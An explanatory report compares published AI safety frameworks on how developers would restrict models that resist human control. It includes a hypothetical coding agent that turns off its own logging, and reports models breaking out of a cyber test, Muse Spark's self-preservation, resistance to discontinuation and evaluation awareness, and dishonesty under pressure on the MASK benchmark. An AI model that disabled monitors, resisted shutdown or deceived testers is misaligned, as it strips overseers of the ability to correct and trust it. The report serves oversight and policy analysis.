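# What published AI safety frameworks say about restricting models that resist human control

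## What is a frontier safety framework, and what does it mean to limit a model?

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Severe here means many deaths, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research non-profit that first proposed the idea.

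Most of these policies work by an if-then rule. The developer picks an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding someone with basic training through making a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which the framework requires new safeguards or a decision to hold back. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, from changes in its training to limits on who gets access. Staff test each new model against the threshold. If the model falls below it, work continues as before. If the model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to train the model further or release it. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, treats this as a separate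 threshold. If the risk is still too high, the model has reached what *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) calls a red line, and the developer must pause until it can make the system safe.

Developers publish other safety documents that are easy to confuse with a framework. A system card comes out with a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report appears periodically and gives the developer's assessment of the risk from its models as a group. Both cover existing models, while a framework commits the developer (on paper, at least) before anyone knows the test results. A legislature or regulator decides what a legal compliance document must contain, whereas developers choose the contents of a framework. That distinction is now less clear because California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so one document may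 serve both purposes.

Developers do not publish a single document that explains who controls what inside the company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines information from frameworks, system cards, risk reports and statutes to describe who controls what at a typical frontier developer.

### From company policy to law

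Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its own that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Magic, a developer of coding models, in July 2024.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. METR counts four companies that signed later.

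Signatories to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, undertake to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to write down what they will do if a model reaches one, and to assign roles and resources for this work. In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Even then, they should share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A developer can plausibly claim that its plans for restraining a model fall under this exception and should be kept private.

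The companies' commitments don't mention models that escape control, and they left each company to decide whether its framework would address the problem. A day later, the governments at the summit recognised that a model's ability "to evade human oversight" could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024).

Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner, welcomed the pledges at the time and said regulation would have to accompany them. California and the European Union have since written parts of the idea into their rules. The companies keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of them from February to May 2026, so a claim about what "the framework" requires is unclear unless it names the version.

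### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm. A model can also act against its developer's wishes with no ill-intentioned person involved. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, restrict or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control but need not, because a misaligned model that staff can switch off at will is still under control. Loss of control can also have more ordinary causes. Carlucci and colleagues point to reviewers who come to trust an agent's code too readily, and to monitoring that covers only part of its work.

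A plan for misuse may not help at all with a model that itself resists direction. If a stranger uses a chatbot to prepare a cyberattack, the developer can close the account, check identities more strictly and train the model to refuse such requests. If a model working inside the company starts to evade its limits, there is no account to close, and the users are the developer's own engineers, whose identities are already known. Training the model to refuse bad requests does little because nobody made one. Researchers also often work with versions that lack the public model's guardrails, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains.

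The gap is widest in internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before release. Transformer notes that, by Anthropic's account, the company's model Claude writes over 80% of its internal code. A capable enough model in that position could sabotage researchers' experiments even if no one outside the company ever used it.

Industry practice focuses more on misuse than on models that act against human intentions. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling, in which developers work out what to guard against, as anticipating how "threat actors" might use AI to cause harm, so the exercise starts from a human adversary. The Forum also says frameworks should cover autonomous behaviour that conflicts with human intentions, but adds that there is no established way to assess it. Its companion report on safeguards includes monitoring of inputs and outputs among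 the measures that help with both problems. But a developer can have this monitoring in place without a rule for what to do when it detects the model itself acting against human intentions.

The terms are less settled than the definitions above suggest. Carlucci and colleagues found "loss of control" used for anything from a permanent end of human oversight to a temporary departure from intended behaviour. They judge that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice defines it completely enough for consistent oversight. Their own definition, for models inside a company, is more practical. It says that people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit is useful because a company that can switch a model off only after the harm is done has not kept control of it.

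Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to talk of "rogue" AI and lost control. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Khlaaf responded that such talk confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function (the score that training pushes a model to maximise) on a task people had assigned. She may well be right about the cause, but someone has to decide what the model may still access before the cause is settled. If anything, her objection is a reason to base plans on a model's conduct rather than its motives.

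### What a developer can restrict

Limiting a model can mean quite different things. From mildest to most severe:

1. **Withhold release.** The public does not get the model. Staff may go on using it.
2. **Limit who may use it.** Access shrinks to certain customers, or to named people inside the company.
3. **Cut its permissions.** The model keeps running but loses some of its tools, files or network access, or the right to change code without a person's approval.
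4. **Pause its work or training.** Running tasks stop, and so does any training that would make the model more capable.
5. **Take it offline.** Nobody runs it for any purpose.

The measures are ordered by how much they burden the developer, but a more burdensome measure does not always protect more. Withholding release does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, drawing on reporting by Axios, describes laboratory staff debating whether to release their newest models, keep them for internal use or stop developing them. Keeping a model for internal use goes no further than withholding release, the mildest measure on the list. An OpenAI spokesperson described most of the other measures in a statement to TechCrunch, carried in Italian by Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), saying that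 the company has a process for restricting permissions, suspending workloads, limiting deployment or taking a model offline, and has used it.

A containment plan is a procedure, prepared in advance, that starts when a developer detects a model trying to get round human control. It sets out which permissions the developer revokes, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut it off completely. This definition, as reported by Inc. Russia, comes from Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit that develops standards for controlling AI and that rated five developers' public material in August 2026. A company can have such a plan without publishing it, so the absence of a public plan does not prove that none exists.

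Many frameworks have halting clauses, which METR describes as commitments to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are in place. These clauses depend on what a model could do, so they differ from a containment plan, which responds to something the model has done. If staff caught a model tampering with its own monitoring while it was well below every capability threshold in the framework, the halting clause would not apply.

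### Five questions and an invented case

A reader can put the same five questions to any developer's plan:

1. What triggers it?
2. Who decides?
3. What does the developer restrict?
4. What must someone show before work resumes?
5. May the company set the rule aside?

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses an unreleased model as a coding agent, which carries out tasks on its own with software tools and can edit the company's code and start computing jobs. One afternoon, an engineer happens to notice that there is no record of what the agent did between nine and noon. Her team had told it to speed up a slow set of tests. The tests do run faster, but one of the agent's changes turned off its own logging. Nobody can tell whether the agent was trying to hide something or only trying to speed up the tests, and forty other copies of the model are running elsewhere in the company.

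A complete plan would define its trigger as something the engineer can check, such as any change an agent makes to its own monitoring or any unexplained gap in its logs longer than a few minutes. It would not ask her to prove intent, and it could not rely on the agent's log alone, because that log failed here. These requirements are hard to meet. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do, and the engineer here found the gap by luck. Monitoring that works may still be slow. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute delay, a figure from the public material they used, is short enough given how fast an agent acts.

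The engineer then has to know whom to call, and that person has to be able to act without waiting for a meeting. A complete answer names a role and a deputy who can restrict the agent without the consent of the team whose deadline depends on it. In their composite of published sources, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority for widening a model's deployment, but none for narrowing it or for pausing, restricting or rerouting the model. They add that people inside the companies may hold this authority even though no published document names them.

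The developer has to restrict more than the one agent, because the other forty copies run on the same trained parameters and may well do the same thing when given a similar task. Under the plan, the developer would remove every copy's ability to alter monitoring, cut off all of the first agent's access to the company's code, and freeze the morning's changes until a person has reviewed them. It would also put any release on hold and limit who may still run the model, perhaps to a small investigating team in a sandbox (a closed test environment). The plan would set in advance when the model goes offline, for example if a second copy switches off its logs or if the investigators can't reconstruct the missing three hours by the end of the day.

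The pressure to cut corners will probably be greatest when people want to restart, since idle agents cost money. The plan should therefore list the evidence required for a restart, beginning with that reconstruction and an explanation of why the agent made the change. Testers should then give the corrected agent similar tasks and watch whether it leaves its logging alone. An assurance that the company has retrained the model would not be enough, because the Frontier Model Forum regards the reliability of such training as an open question. Another copy of the same model should not do the checking. For a model with this much access, a developer might also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone outside the agent's team would have to approve it. The Forum reports that some developers have begun to explore such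 documents.

Finally, suppose that a rival is about to release a comparable model and the chief executive wants the agents back in service by Friday. A framework may include a competitor clause, which makes a commitment depend on what rival developers do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard could hold one developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards, but it also warns that judging risk against other developers' practices can let the accepted level of risk rise gradually. Using the clause in this case would be hard to defend, because a rival's release has no bearing on whether the agent's logs are complete. A complete plan would either rule out an override or specify who can grant one, on what grounds, and how soon the company must disclose it. It would also have to address the possibility that the company avoids the restriction by publishing a new version of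 the framework while the agents are still out of service.

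## Which developers have published a framework, and which frameworks cover loss of control?

Of the twenty companies that have signed the Seoul commitments, twelve had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) of China, Mistral AI of France, Inflection AI of the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

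The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Tencent are not among the twenty. None of them promised at Seoul to publish anything, and METR's survey contains no framework from them. Both of METR's lists date from the end of 2025, so any of these companies may have published one since. A company may also have a safety policy that METR would not count as a framework.

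Mistral has signed a commitment to set thresholds but has not published a framework, so readers can't tell where the thresholds are or who would act on them. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has published a framework, but it does not cover loss of control. G42 wrote its conditions for halting a model with biological and cyber threats in mind. Its staff might well apply them to a model that resisted control, but the framework's stated risks do not oblige them to.

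### The twelve frameworks

METR's survey is the best starting point, but parts of it are out of date. Three frameworks published since then change how their developers treat loss of control: Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). METR surveyed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is now at version 3.4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind also updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so METR's entries for both companies may describe older versions.

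In the table, "halt" marks a halting clause.

| Developer | Document | Date and source | Loss of control | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4; v2.2 replaced | 2026; contents of v2.2 from METR | v2.2: not by name; lists autonomous AI research | v2.2: halt development and release |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | METR, December 2025 | Not by name; lists AI self-improvement | Halt development and release |
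| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | METR, December 2025 | Yes, as misalignment | Halt development and release |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework; 2025 framework replaced | Meta, April 2026 | Yes | Develop or release only with adequate safeguards |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework; 2025 version replaced | Microsoft, February 2026 | Yes, but without thresholds | Pause development and release |
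| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework; three 2025 documents replaced | xAI, June 2026 | Yes | "May" temporarily shut a system down |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | METR, December 2025 | Not by name; lists automated AI research | Halt release |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | METR, December 2025 | In part, as autonomous replication | Halt development |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | METR, December 2025 | Yes | Halt release |
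| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | METR, December 2025 | No | Halt development |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | METR, December 2025 | No | Halt development and release |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | METR, December 2025 | No | No halting clause |

Five of the twelve developers address loss of control directly, if Google DeepMind's "misalignment" counts. As of December 2025, only three did, and Meta and Microsoft have since added it.

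Amazon, Anthropic, Magic and OpenAI tracked related abilities in the versions METR surveyed. The most common is automated AI research, the ability to do the work of the people who build models. A model with this ability could speed up development faster than staff can check it, which is one way of losing control. But testing how well a model does research doesn't measure whether it hides any of that research from its supervisors. Magic's category, autonomous replication, is closer to loss of control. METR defines it as a model's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn the money to keep running.

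METR found that all twelve developers described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) set conditions for halting both development and release. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting release only, while Magic and NVIDIA set them for halting development only. Cohere set no conditions for halting either.

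Naver and xAI were also the only two developers that METR listed as covering "loss of control" by that name. So at the end of 2025, the companies that used the term had committed only to the mildest restriction, holding back a release. Outside graders have been unimpressed by the frameworks as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) estimates that a company that copied every leading practice of its peers would still score only 54%.

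### Meta: from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta pledged that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Tom's Guide reported in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* that for models at high risk, one tier down, Meta would limit internal access and not release the model until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

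Meta replaced that document in April 2026 and announced the new one in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new document repeats the pledge in almost the same words but omits "stop development". Meta now commits only to implementing the measures in its table of risk tiers, where the entry for critical risk is "Develop with Mitigations". Development may continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

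On a strict reading, not much has changed, because a company that may develop a model only with adequate safeguards has to stop when it has none. Meta even concedes that the access limits needed for some critical-tier models are incompatible with active development, which requires a wider team. The new framework is stricter in one respect. A model now reaches the critical tier if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the 2025 thresholds depended on whether it would "uniquely enable" one. But Meta has replaced a plain public promise with its own executives' judgement, and it will tighten access to a critical model's parameters only as far as is "commercially practicable". Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether Meta was right to call a risk acceptable than whether it had stopped development.

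Meta's framework has a new and fairly specific section on loss of control. It defines the term as people losing the ability to steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that could do a great deal in the real world, with no practical way to regain that ability. For now, the section focuses on two controls whose failure would make disasters possible. It doesn't try to list the disasters, since many may be impossible to foresee.

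The first is the ability to evaluate a model before deployment. Meta could lose this if AI-driven research produced new abilities faster than staff could test for them, or if a model's behaviour in tests stopped predicting its behaviour in use. The second is the ability to monitor a model while it works. Meta could lose this if a model disabled or corrupted its monitors, or if it left them running but adapted its behaviour so that they detected nothing. Meta separates sabotage from evasion because they require different abilities and different safeguards.

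An agent that switches off its own logging, as in the invented case, closely fits the sabotage scenario, but it would not meet Meta's definition of loss of control if staff could switch the logging back on. The risk tiers also depend on a rating of the model. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign that rating based on evaluations done before safeguards are added, and they also decide on deployment. Meta commits to updating its published report on any model involved in a major incident, and says it has a company-wide incident response programme. The tiers don't specify which permissions an engineer should cut when she finds a three-hour gap in her logs.

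Meta first applied the new framework to Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", the tier that allows deployment. Meta found that the model struggled to pursue a hidden aim without doing visibly worse at its main task, and saw little sign that it could recognise and adapt to the constraints of deployment. In controlled settings, Meta also observed some self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued, which it judged to be within acceptable limits.

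Apollo Research, an outside tester, reported a result relevant to Meta's concern that tests may fail to predict behaviour. Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta acknowledged that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible, which limits how far readers can rely on the "moderate or lower" rating.

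### Microsoft: a named risk without thresholds

Microsoft added loss of control to its framework in February 2026, a year after the first version. Microsoft describes it as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms" until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the deployed model. The company's change log links the update to new rules in the European Union, New York and California. xAI's 2026 definition uses nearly the same three verbs, and xAI cites the EU's code of practice as the source of its risk categories. The new rules may largely explain why loss of control entered these documents in 2026.

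Microsoft sorts models into four levels for most of the risks it tracks. For example, a model that can do several days' worth of general work on its own rates as high for autonomy, and one that can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the human cost rates as critical. Models at either level need further review and safeguards before deployment. Executive officers or their delegates then decide whether to deploy, based on a written case that the remaining risk is low or medium and the benefits outweigh it.

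Microsoft's framework sets no thresholds for loss of control. Microsoft says it is still researching how to evaluate models for this risk and how much of it to accept. Its early-warning tests measure general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and are run during training, before deployment and at least every six months. A model that scores well is examined more closely, but the tests don't measure whether it would willingly accept correction.

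Microsoft makes a general promise that is firmer than Meta's. If it identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it says "we will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards are adequate. The promise applies to any risk under the framework, so it presumably covers loss of control. But Microsoft must first identify the risk, and it has not published how much loss-of-control risk it would consider too much. It deserves some credit for leaving this gap visible rather than filling it with a poor test.

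### xAI and the MASK threshold

xAI did publish a number. Its first draft, xAI (2025), appeared in February of that year, covered only future models not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the company set one numerical condition for release under the heading of loss of control: a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a benchmark called MASK.

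MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests honesty. As xAI describes it, the test compares a model's response to a neutral question with its response under pressure to lie. Suppose a tester asks whether a drug caused side effects in a trial and the model correctly answers yes. The tester then casts the model as the manufacturer's press officer and asks again. If the model now says no, it has contradicted what it evidently knows, and the answer counts as a lie. A model could lie in 49 tests out of 100 and still meet xAI's condition. xAI set a stricter limit for restricted questions about biology and chemistry, requiring the model to answer fewer than one in twenty.

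There is a reasonable case for running a test like this. xAI argues that a propensity to deceive may raise the risk of losing control, and staff can supervise a model more easily if they can believe its answers. But MASK measures what a model says, while resistance to control is largely a matter of what it does. The agent in the invented case switched off its own logging, but it might have admitted this at once if the engineer had asked, and an agent like that could get a perfect score on MASK. A model may also do badly on the test because it follows instructions too readily and lies when given the role of press officer, which is little evidence that it would resist being shut down.

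Meta's results for Muse Spark and three rival models illustrate the problem. They include each model's scores on MASK and on a test of agentic misalignment, which checks for harmful conduct when a model acts on its own. A higher score appears to be better on MASK, and a lower one on the other test.

| Model | MASK | Agentic misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Muse Spark | 89.1 | 47.7 |
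| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark are almost equally honest under pressure, but only one has a clean record on the second test. If the MASK figures are honesty rates, Muse Spark would have passed xAI's threshold by a wide margin. A good MASK score therefore can't replace a test of resistance. Still, four models are too few to show that the two traits are unrelated, and the model with the worst MASK score also did worst on misalignment.

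*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That seems right about the framework's threshold, but a little strong about honesty in general.

xAI listed safeguards next to the threshold but did not state any connection between them. It wrote that it trains its models to be honest and to obey a hierarchy of instructions, and that it uses a system prompt (a standing high-level instruction) to tell them not to deceive users. These measures apply whatever the score. xAI did not specify which of them it would strengthen if a model lied in 60% of tests, or how it would confirm that the change had worked. It also reserved the option to release a model whose expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a particular benchmark.

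Within about a week, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose dishonesty rate of 71.9% exceeded the threshold, as the same critic pointed out in a coda to the LessWrong version of the essay. xAI argued in the model card that the release was safe because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and because it was meant for agentic coding, so xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The first reason has some merit, but the second is a reason for greater concern, because a coding agent with access to files and tools has far more opportunity than a chatbot to interfere with its own oversight.

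xAI has since dropped the rule. The December version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated it unchanged, and in April the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still treated loss of control as one of two main risks. But the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither the MASK condition nor any other numerical threshold. xAI now refers to risk tiers and safety margins without publishing figures for them. The old threshold was a bad one, but it let an outsider catch xAI breaking its own rule, which nobody could do with the new framework.

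The 2026 framework is better in other respects. xAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It tests agents in closed environments and commits to going ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. METR had not credited the August 2025 version with any condition for halting development.

xAI also comes closer than Meta or Microsoft to describing what it would do with a running system. The trigger is a critical incident or imminent threat, which xAI may learn of from monitoring, internal tests, employees or users. If leaving a system on would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a risk, xAI may shut it down completely for a time. In 2025 the same step required a higher likelihood of a "catastrophic event", so the bar has come down.

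xAI's plan at least partly answers three of the five questions: what triggers it, what the developer restricts and when work resumes. On when work resumes, xAI says only that the shutdown lasts until it has "developed a more targeted response", and it doesn't require evidence that the response works. On who decides, xAI mentions "risk owners" but doesn't name a role that can order the shutdown. The question of setting the rule aside hardly arises, because xAI says only that it "may" act. Another listed step, revoking the user accounts involved, belongs in a plan for misuse.

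### Amazon and the smaller frameworks

According to METR's survey, Amazon's framework sets critical capability thresholds in three areas: offensive cyber operations, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". METR also found conditions for halting release, a testing schedule and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, but no conditions for halting development.

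Amazon's framework leaves much uncovered for a model that resists control. Of its three areas, only automated AI research involves a model working largely by itself, and that area concerns what the model can do rather than whether it obeys. The framework's only halting condition applies to release, so the company's own engineers would still have access to a model that crossed a threshold, and the development team would be in charge of its safeguards.

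Naver, the South Korean internet company, is unusual among the smaller developers. Its framework treats loss of control and misuse as the two main categories of risk, but METR does not count Naver among the nine developers with capability thresholds. The framework sets conditions for halting release but not development.

Magic gave illustrative ability levels for each of its risks, including autonomous replication, and committed to developing detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models. G42 monitors for two abilities, helping with biological threats and with cyberattacks. NVIDIA considers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination, but does not list resistance to control among them. It does take a model's level of autonomy into account when it assigns a risk category, which recognises that an agent can be riskier than a chatbot.

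Cohere's framework focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, not loss of control. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe. That may be sensible for a company that sells language models to businesses. But it means that although twelve developers have published frameworks, fewer have said anything about models that resist human control.

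## What does Anthropic say it would do?

Anthropic promises to report regularly on the risk that its models act against human control. It has not published a procedure for restricting a model that does so, and Guidelight gave the company zero for a containment plan in August 2026. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter, at least on paper. Anthropic pledged to hold back a dangerous model unless it had adequate safeguards, which at a certain level of ability had to include a written argument about misalignment. Now, whether Anthropic has to hold a model back depends largely on its competitors.

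### The affirmative case

The 2023 version of the policy had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint that called for more testing, and added a threshold for automated AI research, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). By May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect, the research threshold had two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI development.

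The lower level covered models that could automate a junior researcher's job. Anthropic worried that a model trusted with such work could sabotage it from inside the company. So in addition to protecting the model's parameters from theft, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that "identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explains how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. This case, a safety case for misalignment in this report's terms, would cover the model's abilities, the evidence about its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

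The rule had some force because Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold. If it could not, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It also described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

But Anthropic had designed the practical steps for other problems. If it lacked the required protection against misuse, it would first try a quick substitute, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If that failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one. If it could not protect a model's parameters from theft, it would delete them and pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Version 2.2 did not specify what Anthropic would do if it could not complete the affirmative case,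 although the general pledge suggested that it would hold the model back.

Anthropic also promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for emergencies. Its examples were a pause in training at a threshold, a security incident involving a model's parameters, and a severe jailbreak (a way for users to get past a model's safeguards). Version 2.2 mentioned an AI system that "attempts to subvert the goals of its operators" only as an example of a future risk that might require changes to the framework.

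Anthropic practised writing the case in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which covers the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. The report rates the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it did not have to make an affirmative case. It admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

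METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence from public use would be missing for a model that Anthropic used only internally.

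### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the rule two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision and gave its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic said the earlier policy had committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

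The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the old policy's affirmative case is now among the recommendations for the industry, under which a developer "should make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage" of a kind that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic itself commits to describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and "the overall level of risk in our Risk Reports". It also expects to meet the industry recommendations but says it cannot guarantee this.

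The research threshold also rose. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, which is a far higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. The burden of proof has shifted too, because Anthropic once had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise, and now the threshold counts as crossed when Anthropic decides that it is. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR raises the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. The doubling test addresses this in principle, but Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize",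 and it revised the definition in April and July.

The timing looks awkward because Anthropic dropped the requirement to make an affirmative case just as it was finding that case hard to make. But it had also just published much of the analysis that such a case would have contained, even though version 2.2 did not require it to. Under the new policy, a model no longer has to reach the research threshold before Anthropic analyzes misalignment.

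That analysis now belongs in the Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), is dated February. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in an earlier report. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The requirements for internal models help outsiders, who otherwise learn little about such models.

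The Frontier Safety Roadmap, the other new document, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments". The most relevant goal is "eyes on everything", under which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic plans to achieve this by the time its models cross the research threshold. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two other goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

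### Version 3.4 and the five questions

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a model's position in the company triggers action on misalignment. The relevant category covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach many sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". An AI coding agent inside a large developer could easily fit. But a model enters the category because of what it could do, and the result is an entry in a Risk Report. The policy requires no response to a model's actions, such as switching off its own logging. Staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, but the agent in the invented case would not have breached the policy.

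Version 3.4 is clearer about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, "will make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide on any resulting development or deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, receive the decision and the Risk Report promptly afterwards. Under version 2.2, they received such decisions before the company went ahead. Version 3.4 requires their explicit approval only when Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

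This arrangement suits a document that comes out two to four times a year, but not an urgent problem, such as an engineer discovering that three hours of logs are missing. Anthropic's chief executive could presumably order an agent offline within minutes, but version 3.4 names nobody who can do so in his absence and sets no deadline.

Anthropic's own commitments mention only one kind of restriction, delaying development and deployment, and only in the appendix on competitors. More specific measures appear in its recommendations for the industry, where Anthropic says a strong argument would probably include measures such as "monitoring and/or restricting AI behavior and usage internally." In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to prepare and rehearse emergency procedures. Version 3.4 omits this promise, though Anthropic may still maintain such procedures.

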